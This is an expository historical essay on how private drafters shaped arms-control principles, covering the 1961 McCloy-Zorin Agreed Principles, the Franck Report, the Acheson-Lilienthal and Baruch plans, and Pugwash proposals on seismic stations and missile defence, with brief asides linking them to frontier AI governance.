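# Private Drafting of Principles for Arms-Control Agreements, from Nuclear Weapons to Frontier AI

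## How a private text can become international law

An arms-control agreement is a written undertaking between states to limit, give up, or restrict the use of a kind of weapon. Only states can make one, but people who hold no government office have often written down what such an agreement should contain, sometimes years before any government was willing to negotiate. Physicists from the American atomic bomb project did this in 1945, and campaigners against landmines did it in the 1990s. Researchers and activists are now doing it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The general term is private initiative, which means drafting by people who do not act for a government, whoever pays for their work. "Private" here does not mean secret, as campaigners mostly publish their work, while diplomats mostly bargain behind closed doors.

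### From an idea to a treaty in force

An agreement begins as an idea, such as a ban on nuclear testing. Somebody then turns the idea into principles, which are short statements of what an agreement must achieve or forbid, without the definitions, thresholds and procedures needed to make them work as law. "All states shall stop nuclear testing under international control" is a principle. Negotiators would still have to decide whether a very small underground explosion counts as a test, who may look for one, and what happens to a country that refuses to admit inspectors.

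The next step is for governments to adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to begin bargaining over a text. The mandate fixes the text's subject and sometimes its legal force. Governments fight hard over mandates because a state that wants no treaty can usually stop one more easily at this point than by walking away from a finished text. If they agree on a mandate, delegations work on a draft treaty, a full text in articles that cover definitions, obligations, verification and entry into force. Verification is how parties check that the others keep the agreement, and it may consist of declarations, on-site inspectors, seismometers, satellites, or a mix of these.

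Once the negotiators settle the text, governments sign it. A signature normally signals support without binding the state to the main obligations. The state binds itself by ratifying the treaty, which means completing whatever its own law requires (in the United States, a two-thirds vote of the Senate) and formally consenting. The treaty enters into force when enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it, and inspectors start work only after that.

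Private drafters can come up with the idea, write the principles and, with good lawyers, write a whole draft treaty. They cannot adopt a mandate, sign or ratify, so officials must take up the text before it can become law.

### Who drafts, and how the text reaches a government

The drafters are usually either an invited expert group or a citizens' campaign. An expert group is small and meets in private. A convenor picks its members for their knowledge and standing, and they write for officials. The standard example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs began meeting in 1957. A campaign recruits anyone who agrees with it and writes for voters and legislators, so its organizers want a demand short enough to fit on a ballot paper.

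Either sort of drafter can write principles or a draft treaty. Principles are quick to agree on because each signatory can fill in the missing details in its own way. A draft treaty takes far longer and gives opponents something to object to in every article, but it is a much better test of whether the idea would work as law.

Expert groups have mostly relied on members who advise officials. Unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, often held with their governments' knowledge, are called track-two dialogues. Some of these experts form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a view of a problem's causes and remedies and carry it into policy. For example, a physicist who has agreed with Soviet colleagues about what seismometers can detect, and who then briefs the White House, can influence policy without a vote or a petition.

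A private text can also enter negotiations through a state whose diplomats submit it as their own proposal. The state need not be a great power. In April 1962 eight countries without nuclear weapons, including India, Mexico and Sweden, submitted a joint memorandum on a nuclear test ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Within days the Soviet Union said it was willing to consider their proposals as a basis for further talks, and Britain and the United States accepted the memorandum as one of the bases, according to a progress report that the United Nations (1962) circulated. The memorandum came from governments, but a private group that persuades one such government to sponsor its text can get the same hearing.

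A friendly state can also take the more modest step of having the text circulated as a UN document, which requires little more than an ambassador's letter with the text attached. The text then gets a document number, translations and a place in the official record, but no other government has endorsed it. The last route is votes and public pressure, which a campaign uses to make refusal politically damaging for reluctant officials. Such pressure affects governments even when no campaign has drafted anything, as the most instructive case of agreed principles shows.

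### The Agreed Principles of 1961

Two governments wrote this text without a private drafter, so it is a clean test of how much principles can achieve when both parties have the power to carry them out. In 1959 the Soviet Union proposed "general and complete disarmament", under which every country would disband its armed forces except for what it needed to keep order at home. The UN General Assembly adopted this as a goal. A committee of ten nations then held negotiations, which the Soviet side broke off in June 1960. In 1961 John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, held three rounds of talks in Washington, Moscow and New York to find a basis for resuming negotiations.

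McCloy's first draft, in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, set as the purpose "the widest possible area of agreement" on measures leading towards controlled universal disarmament. Zorin found that too vague. He wanted a single treaty with a time limit for the whole programme, and he suspected the Americans of aiming for isolated measures that would bring "control over armaments", as American diplomats reported in the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*. But by mid-September McCloy was offering a preamble that followed Soviet wording, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), and four days later the Americans reported that Zorin had accepted their whole text except for one sentence.

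The two governments sent the result to the General Assembly on 20 September, and it became the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961). It has eight principles:

- The goal is general and complete disarmament, together with reliable procedures for settling disputes peacefully.
- States keep only the non-nuclear forces that they need for internal order, and supply men for a UN peace force.
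- The programme covers armed forces and bases, all weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, military training and military spending.
- Disarmament goes by stages with time limits, and no stage begins until the parties have verified the one before.
- At no stage may any state gain a military advantage.
- Strict international control applies from beginning to end, under a new International Disarmament Organization whose inspectors may go wherever verification requires, with no veto.
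- Institutions for keeping the peace grow stronger as arms disappear.
- The parties seek the widest possible agreement as early as possible, and may carry out partial measures on the way.

This is a remarkable amount of common ground for two hostile powers in the middle of a crisis over Berlin. But it leaves out nearly everything a general or a treaty lawyer would ask about. The two governments did not specify the number of stages, the dates, the quantities or the order in which weapons would be eliminated. They had not even agreed on which countries should negotiate.

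The sentence that Zorin refused would have required verification to ensure both that agreed reductions took place and that the forces and arms each side kept did not exceed agreed levels. Suppose a country declares 300 missiles and destroys 90 of them in front of inspectors. The inspectors can confirm that 90 were destroyed, but they cannot tell whether 210 or 500 remain unless they are allowed to inspect the rest. The Americans worried about this, while the Soviets feared that inspectors who could look at the remaining missiles would also learn where they were while both countries were still armed.

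In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean advised Washington to drop the sentence. They argued that the Soviets had accepted so much American language that if the United States refused, it would seem to be looking for a pretext to avoid agreement. Agreeing, they said, would break the Soviet "monopoly" on the slogan of general and complete disarmament. They planned to restate the American position on inspection in a letter to Zorin, a memorandum filed with the UN, the American disarmament plan and public speeches, so that the omission would do no harm. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the White House that he could accept the text if the press was carefully briefed, since it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan".

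The remaining text of the sixth principle fairly supported both readings. The Americans could cite the words "firm assurance that all parties are honouring their obligations", since an obligation to keep no more than 210 missiles would be one of them. The Soviet side could cite the clause that tied the extent of control to the disarmament measures under way at each stage.

The split became public at once. McCloy's letter to Zorin, dated the same day as the joint statement, called inspection of retained arms "a key element in the United States position". Zorin quoted those words at the United Nations on 15 November and rejected the idea (*First Committee, 1195th Meeting*, 1961). He said that control had to apply to disarmament, and that control over the arms states kept would amount to "legalized espionage" and favour states with aggressive intentions. He repeated the Soviet leader Nikita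 Khrushchev's offer to accept Western proposals on control if the West accepted the Soviet disarmament programme. The two governments disagreed partly about what should come first, because the Americans would not disarm far without knowing what arms the Soviet Union still had, and the Soviet government wanted the West to commit itself to disarming before it revealed them.

The UN welcomed the statement anyway. On 13 December the two powers presented a joint resolution, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by acclamation the same evening. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, repeated that dropping the sentence had not changed his government's position, and Zorin acknowledged that the parties had not agreed on control. Both speeches are in the United Nations minutes, *First Committee, 1218th Meeting* (1961). The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 1722 on 20 December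 without a vote, as the United Nations table of that session's resolutions shows. The resolution welcomed the joint statement, as an October draft in the State Department's *Telegram 913 to USUN, October 13* had already done. It gave the negotiations their mandate by recommending that they rest on the eight principles and endorsing a negotiating committee of eighteen nations. Zorin had wanted a draft treaty by 1 June 1962, but the resolution asked only for a progress report by then.

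Opinions differed on what the principles were worth. Kennedy (1961), in *Letter of Commendation to John J. McCloy*, credited the talks with clearing away many misunderstandings, though a letter of thanks would be expected to praise them. In the Assembly's committee, one delegate thought detailed negotiation could settle the remaining differences over verification (United Nations minutes). At the following meeting, another warned against overestimating general principles, since everything depended on how the parties interpreted them and wrote them into a treaty (United Nations minutes), and events over the next six months supported his warning.

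### Two draft treaties and no treaty

The committee began meeting in Geneva in March 1962. The Soviet delegation submitted a draft treaty on the second day, and the Americans followed in April with a long treaty outline, reprinted as the United Nations' *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* (1962). Each delegation had copied whole phrases from the joint statement. Both texts have three stages, a ban on military advantage at any stage, and an International Disarmament Organization. They differ on the points that the joint statement had left open.

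| | Soviet draft, March 1962 | American outline, April 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four years for the whole programme | Three years for the first stage alone |
| Missiles and bombers in the first stage | Destroy all means of delivering nuclear weapons | Cut each listed type by 30 per cent, in three yearly steps |
| Nuclear weapons | Destroy all stockpiles within the four years | Stop making material for weapons at first; study how to reduce stockpiles later |
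| Inspection | Whatever each disarmament measure needs for its own verification | Check the cuts, and also give assurance that retained arms do not exceed agreed levels |

The last row contains the deleted sentence. The Americans had restored it and listed it among the "principles" at the start of their outline.

The two sides disagreed just as much about the first stage. Zorin had complained in November that an earlier American plan would weaken Soviet rockets, his country's main means of defence, while leaving American bases abroad untouched, and that this broke the principle against military advantage. The Soviet draft therefore removed foreign bases along with the rockets in the first stage. American planners could have replied that losing every bomber, missile and overseas base at the start would leave their allies facing a large Soviet army next door. Both governments had accepted the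 principle of equal security, but neither could find a first step that the other considered equal.

By the end of May the committee had held 46 plenary meetings. According to the United Nations progress report, it had a working draft of the preamble, which still contained alternative wordings, and was still working on a preliminary draft of the first part. No treaty on general and complete disarmament ever followed. By 1967 the same committee was giving high priority to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*. The first stage of the American outline had covered that subject in a few lines, next to a ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. States turned both prohibitions into separate treaties before the end of the decade. The eighth principle had allowed for partial measures of this kind.

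The episode gives limited reason for caution about agreed principles. The American government had been ready to negotiate without any, so the statement may have done little more than bring both sides back to the talks. Other cases give conflicting evidence on whether principles should come first.

### A private plan with the details filled in

By then, private drafters had already attempted what the two governments put off. Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, published *World Peace Through World Law* in 1958. They rewrote the UN Charter article by article and added a detailed plan for complete disarmament in yearly steps, with an inspection service and a world police force. It is a very full draft treaty in the terms set out above.

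Its main elements resemble the principles of 1961 closely enough to suggest influence, and there were personal links. Clark knew McCloy, and Sohn advised the American government's disarmament agency in the 1960s. But the Soviet proposal of 1959 had already put general and complete disarmament on the UN's agenda, which offers another explanation for the resemblance. When McCloy and Dean defended the joint statement to Washington, they cited bargaining position and public opinion and mentioned no outside author.

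The better evidence of influence concerns zonal inspection, a technique that Sohn promoted. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the arms in each. At every step of disarmament, inspectors would choose some zones and search them thoroughly. Their access would increase as the country disarmed, so no country would have to open all its territory at the start. This directly addressed the dispute over retained arms, and American negotiators offered a version of it in 1962 as one possible method. The Soviet government did not accept it as a solution.

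## The atomic scientists and the 1946 plan for international control

The dispute over inspection that McCloy and Zorin left unsettled in 1961 began in 1945. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, started it before the public knew about the bomb.

### What the scientists asked for in 1945

By the spring of 1945 the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had done most of its work, and its staff had time to reconsider the bomb. On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton briefed them on the advice an official committee in Washington was giving about it. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history. Nine days later a group of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, finished a report. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted it, and Franck and the Hungarian-born physicist Leo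 Szilard were responsible for its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the claim that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and a country covering a fifth of the world's land would surely find uranium. A larger arsenal would be of little help, because a rival who feared being outgunned would have a strong reason to strike first. Franck and his colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

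They then proposed that the United States reveal the weapon in a demonstration before representatives of the United Nations, "on the desert or a barren island", because a government that dropped it on Japan without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. People who cite the report tend to forget that they also advised putting off even the demonstration if American leaders thought international control unlikely, since it would start the arms race early. Their argument was mostly about bargaining and lead time, though it was also partly moral.

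The group's principles for control itself were tentative, "only some preliminary suggestions". An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for large-scale bomb production, but countries would then have to do without nuclear power. Or the board could allow unlimited production and keep records of every pound of uranium mined. Producers might also have to "denature" their material, which meant diluting it so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a long purification process.

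Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The official committee reconsidered and stood by its advice to use the bomb. Its scientific panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard's memorandum had failed to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, according to La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. He then tried petitions. His version of 3 July asked President Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", as Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the version that 70 people signed, asked him only to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding, and not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and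 had refused them. The signers warned of rival powers holding such weapons without control, but proposed no system of control. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the text before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's note on the *Szilard Petition*.

Both texts were written under military secrecy and could appeal only to officials, who were free to ignore them. After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and groups at the project's sites joined in what became the Federation of American Scientists. The federation wanted civilians rather than the army to run atomic research at home, and it wanted international control abroad. Congress largely met the first demand in 1946 by creating a civilian commission. The Chicago group also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which printed a censored version of the Franck Report in May 1946.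 The associations were still campaigning for international control as a goal, and someone had to work out a plan for it.

### From physics to principles

The United States, Britain and Canada endorsed international control in November 1945, and the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. Byrnes needed a proposal for the American delegate to present to it, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its members included General Leslie Groves, the army head of the Manhattan Project, and John McCloy, who later negotiated with Zorin in 1961. The committee picked five consultants: David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who served as chairman; Oppenheimer; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

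This was an expert group but not a private initiative. The government chose its members, gave them access to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and published their report as a basis for discussion. Franck had needed to get his report to Washington and hope officials would consider it, whereas Acheson's committee worked through two drafts with its consultants and endorsed the third as a framework.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They wrote that they had expected only to list some options with their strengths and weaknesses. Like most people at the time, they began by trying to make inspection work, but what they learned over seven weeks changed their minds.

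If every country promised not to build bombs but kept its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do with them at every stage from the mine onwards, because a reactor that makes plutonium for power stations also makes it for bombs. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one plant that enriched uranium by diffusion, and they would have to check on people of every rank as well as on meters and accounts. They would need to know as much as the operators, who might be hiding new methods from them. Few able scientists would want the job, and the board called the motive for doing it "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

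The board thought the political problems were even worse than the technical ones. Countries competing in a dangerous industry will suspect each other, and a country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat first, which even the most skilled inspectors could not remove.

But the physics also made the problem smaller. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process, and rich deposits of either occur only in special geological conditions. A control system could therefore concentrate on two metals and the places where they are found. (Some people now hope that advanced chips can play the part of uranium in an AI treaty, though chips differ from ore in ways that matter.)

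The board next divided the whole field roughly into activities that were dangerous in themselves and those that were not. It counted an activity as dangerous if, either as it stood or after subtle alteration, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium used in bombs), and turning either into a weapon.

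| Dangerous, so for an international authority alone | Safe enough for nations and companies, mostly under licence |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium, and to a lesser extent thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors with denatured fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Power reactors with denatured fuel, under some supervision |
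| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

The right-hand column depended heavily on denaturing, the shakiest part of the scheme. Barnard and colleagues admitted that someone with enough skill could reverse it, and that the line between safe and dangerous would move. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves had to convene scientists within two weeks of publication to review how much safety denaturing provided. Diluting uranium makes it useless for bombs until someone enriches it again, but plutonium has proved much harder to denature.

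The last step, ownership, was the cleverest idea in the report and came directly from asking what made inspection hard. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the uranium, run the mines and the dangerous plants, and lease safe fuel to everyone else. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at motives, because anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority would also do research, so that it could recruit good scientists and recognize new ways of cheating.

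The board wanted the Authority's plants spread among the countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could seize theirs and be no worse off. It did not claim that the Authority could defend the plants. The plan required building bomb-capable plants in countries that had none. If the system collapsed, the major powers would start a nuclear arms race roughly level, which made the plan a large concession for the United States, the one country that was ahead.

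The timetable was more favorable to the United States, which would hand over knowledge and plants in stages, with bomb design last. Acheson's committee noted in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset, and left the date for stopping to "the highest policy". A Soviet reader would have found this the most important passage in the document.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

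Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. Most of what Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 came from the board. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work, the licences, the spreading of plants and the stages. Baruch was slightly less strict about ownership, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Campaigners for an AI treaty have recently revived his name for their own proposal.

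Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. The board had relied on early warning, after which other nations would act alone or together. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and to make them "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, so he proposed that no veto should protect a violator from these penalties. He argued that they had to come quickly because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The board had also left open when the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch said it would do so once the control system, including the penalties, was in effective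 operation.

Five days later the Soviet delegate replied with a three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). It reversed the order of the American plan by putting disarmament before control. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy their stocks within three months, and the veto in the Security Council would still apply to any system of control. Only the United States had stocks to destroy. The Soviet Union was still developing a bomb, and the draft provided no international inspectors who could have detected its programme.

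At the end of July, Andrei Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Oppenheimer's board had also found that inspection was not enough, but it concluded that nations must give up the dangerous plants, while Gromyko concluded that they must cooperate.

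The official history, *The Manhattan Project*, says that neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. Papers from Stalin's archive suggest some Soviet movement, at least in words. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose all verification, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was still attacking Baruch's plan as a way to keep the American monopoly.

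At the end of December the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. OSTI's *international control*, an American government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. In June 1947 the Soviet delegation offered regular inspection of declared plants that would stay in national hands. The Western majority considered this too weak. By 1948 it was backing an American proposal to suspend the commission's work, according to UN Security Council minutes.

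### Whether Baruch killed a workable plan

Many accounts blame Baruch. According to a typical one, from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, he added mandatory inspections, the threat of sanctions and an "onerous" clause to the original plan. The claim about inspections is wrong, because the board had already provided for inspectors and access to suspect sites. It is more plausible to blame him for asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes at the United Nations, as the December count confirmed, and the veto was its one reliable protection there. Baruch asked it to give up that protection for very little. Punishing a great power for building bombs would have meant a major war, and changing the Council's voting rules would not have made anyone more willing to fight it.

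Even if Baruch had presented the board's report unchanged, Stalin would still have faced foreign managers in his uranium mines, foreign geologists travelling his country, and an American stockpile that would remain until some later stage. Molotov's complaint about the American monopoly applied to that plan too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In remarks quoted by the Wilson Center, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

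Gromyko had led the refusal, so it suited him to remember it this way, and nobody ever offered Stalin the unamended plan. The crash programme is stronger evidence, because it continued while Soviet diplomats were making concessions on inspection. Stalin would probably have refused either version. Baruch made the refusal easier to defend in public and may have prevented a longer and more informative negotiation, but he probably did not prevent an agreement.

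The plan's central idea never became law. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that belong to nations and companies, but it does not run the world's uranium mines or reactors. The board had declared roughly this arrangement hopeless. The agency has had bad failures, notably in Iraq before 1991, but most countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections and have not built a bomb. Barnard and colleagues were right that inspectors would struggle against a government determined to build one, but they seem to have overestimated how many such governments there would be.

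## The Pugwash scientists, the test ban and the limits on missile defence

By 1955 both superpowers were developing hydrogen bombs, and the plan for an international body to own the world's uranium mines had failed eight years earlier. Scientists outside government tried again, and this time they wanted Soviet colleagues to take part.

### From a manifesto to a meeting

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell turned a BBC broadcast about the hydrogen bomb into a statement and, after consulting Albert Einstein, sent it to scientists in both Cold War blocs. Einstein signed shortly before he died in April 1955. Russell released the text, known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July with eleven signatures.

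The signatories did not expect much from arms-control agreements. They thought that any country at war would break its peacetime promises and start making hydrogen bombs at once. They still considered an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons useful, because it would lower tension and ease the fear of a surprise attack, but they believed the only real remedy was for governments to give up war. As a practical step, they proposed a conference of scientists.

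The conference took two years to arrange. The hardest part was gathering a politically balanced group, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. One signatory, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist and a leading figure in the Soviet-backed World Peace Council, so Western scientists had some reason to suspect another Soviet peace campaign. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host the meeting in Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising prevented it, as The Caravan's *Editor's Pick* recounts. Russell then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio investment banker, to hold it in Eaton's home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Eaton paid for the meeting.

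Twenty-two scientists attended the Pugwash conference in July 1957. They included Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had both worked on the Franck Report, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who became important later. The hostess, Anne Eaton, told her father that the four guests from Moscow arrived "looking as tired as anyone would" after an eighteen-hour journey (*Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*, 1957).

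The participants met in private and came as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, so a physicist could try out a compromise without committing his government or reading about it in the next day's newspaper. The privacy also makes it harder to know what the meetings achieved, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists it among the main obstacles to research on them. The conferences became regular and still take place, and Pugwash had a part in the Rome Declaration on AI of 2026. Two ideas that scientists discussed there in the 1960s reached the Soviet and American leaders.

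### Sealed boxes instead of inspectors

By 1962 American and Soviet diplomats were close to agreement on most of a nuclear test ban, but underground tests were the obstacle. Each country could use its own instruments to detect explosions in the air, in space or under water, so neither needed inspectors for those.

Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves. Seismologists can easily recognize a large explosion, but a small one may look much like the minor earthquakes that are common in Kamchatka or Central Asia. Nearby instruments help because they allow a good estimate of depth, and a source thirty kilometres down is too deep to be a bomb. When the records are inconclusive, someone has to inspect the site. The Soviet government saw such visits as an opportunity for spying, the same objection that Zorin had made to inspecting retained arms.

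At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". A country would allow a station on its soil with no foreign staff, and outsiders would get the station's record of each tremor. The seal would make it hard to tamper with the equipment unnoticed, and without foreign staff the station could not serve as cover for counting missiles.

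Three weeks after the conference ended, the Soviet leader raised the idea in a letter to the American president. Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, credited it to two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, and called it "a sort of mechanical control without men". He offered to accept stations near the borders of the nuclear states and two or three more on the territory of each, but he did not offer on-site inspections. He wrote that prominent Americans and the Soviet participants at the conference had approved of the idea, "so it appears that the scientists are already in agreement".

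Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with two former ambassadors to Moscow, Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson. Bohlen wondered whether Khrushchev had offered automatic stations before. Thompson thought a constant radio signal from each station would help, since monitors would know if the station stopped working, according to the transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*.

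Kennedy replied on 8 October in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He called the Pugwash suggestions "interesting" but said that his own scientists wanted many more than two or three stations. They also told him that the stations would leave some tremors unexplained, so a treaty would still need a modest number of inspections. Khrushchev was offering the stations as a replacement for inspectors, but Kennedy would accept them only to reduce the number needed.

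After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev resumed discussing a test ban, and Khrushchev accepted on-site inspection in principle. They then argued about how many inspections to allow.

| | Soviet offer | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks | Two or three inspections a year, as a possibility | 12 to 20 inspections a year |
| September–October 1962 | Two or three automatic stations inside each nuclear state | Many more stations, and a "modest number" of inspections |
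| December 1962–January 1963 | Three stations, and two or three inspections a year | 8 to 10 inspections a year, and more stations in earthquake zones |
| Final figures, 1963 | Up to three inspections a year | Seven inspections a year |

The figures in the last row come from Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*.

A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections might be enough. Dean insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, he recalled that Kuznetsov had been the one to ask about two or three. If Khrushchev sincerely thought he was meeting an American offer, Kennedy's next letter must have looked like a trick to him.

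That letter, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), also discussed the black boxes in detail. Khrushchev had proposed three locations, all outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Kennedy answered that stations there would help detect tremors but do little to identify them. He wanted several near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, and suggested that sites in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil. He also wanted foreign observers to visit the stations occasionally with portable seismometers, so the boxes would have replaced fewer foreign visits. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the stations but would not accept more than three inspections.

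The difference between three inspections and seven was small in practice. Suppose that fifty tremors a year remain unexplained and one of them is a nuclear test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. They would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but neither figure is close to certainty. The number of inspections mattered more in domestic politics, because Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Khrushchev had told him that the Soviet Union thought inspections unnecessary and accepted them only to reach agreement. Brac blames factions in both countries that resisted any compromise.

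In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed underground testing, so it needed no inspectors or black boxes. The United States and Britain had proposed a similar draft a week before the London conference began, so the scientists there can claim little credit for it. The American retreat from 12 or more inspections to 8 or 10 also probably owed more to the government's own research than to the scientists. According to *Meeting on Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of White House discussions, in the summer of 1962 Kennedy had John McCloy and other advisers study new results from the VELA programme on detecting tests. Pugwash (1987) later claimed to have contributed "in some degree" to measures such as the 1963 treaty, and the correspondence supports little more than that.

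The idea behind the black boxes was later put to use, though the bargaining of 1963 had made that seem unlikely. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Negotiators later included a worldwide network of seismic stations in the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996, although the treaty has not entered into force.

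### Why a defence might be dangerous

The other idea concerned anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Both countries were developing them in the early 1960s. Some American scientists had concluded that ABMs would make both sides less safe, although most people thought they were harmless because they seemed only to save lives.

Suppose each of two countries has 100 missiles, and one builds a defence that can stop 50. Its rival will build 50 more missiles, which costs less than building the defence. The first country then sees a larger force pointed at it and enlarges its own, so both end up with more missiles than before.

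The danger is greater in a crisis. Suppose one country strikes first and destroys 80 of the other's 100 missiles on the ground. If the attacker has no defence, the remaining 20 will devastate it, so it has a very good reason not to strike. If it can shoot down 50 missiles, it may hope to escape unharmed. Leaders on both sides can work this out, and each will worry that the other is about to strike.

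The same scientists also argued that ABMs would not work well against a determined opponent. Even an ineffective defence could lead the other side to build the extra missiles, because its military planners could not count on the defence failing.

Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so they had no reason to object to a weapon because it favoured the side that struck first.

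A large annual conference was poorly suited to long technical arguments. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) describes how participants at the 1960 Moscow conference had already proposed a smaller group for Americans and Soviets alone. After two years of attempts to organize the group, Doty took over on the American side, and the Ford Foundation began funding it in 1963, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. The American committee's members mostly called the project the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, while Kubbig also calls it the Doty group, after its American leader. It met in Moscow and elsewhere until 1975. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin, who went with the group to Moscow, recalled sessions in the headquarters of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

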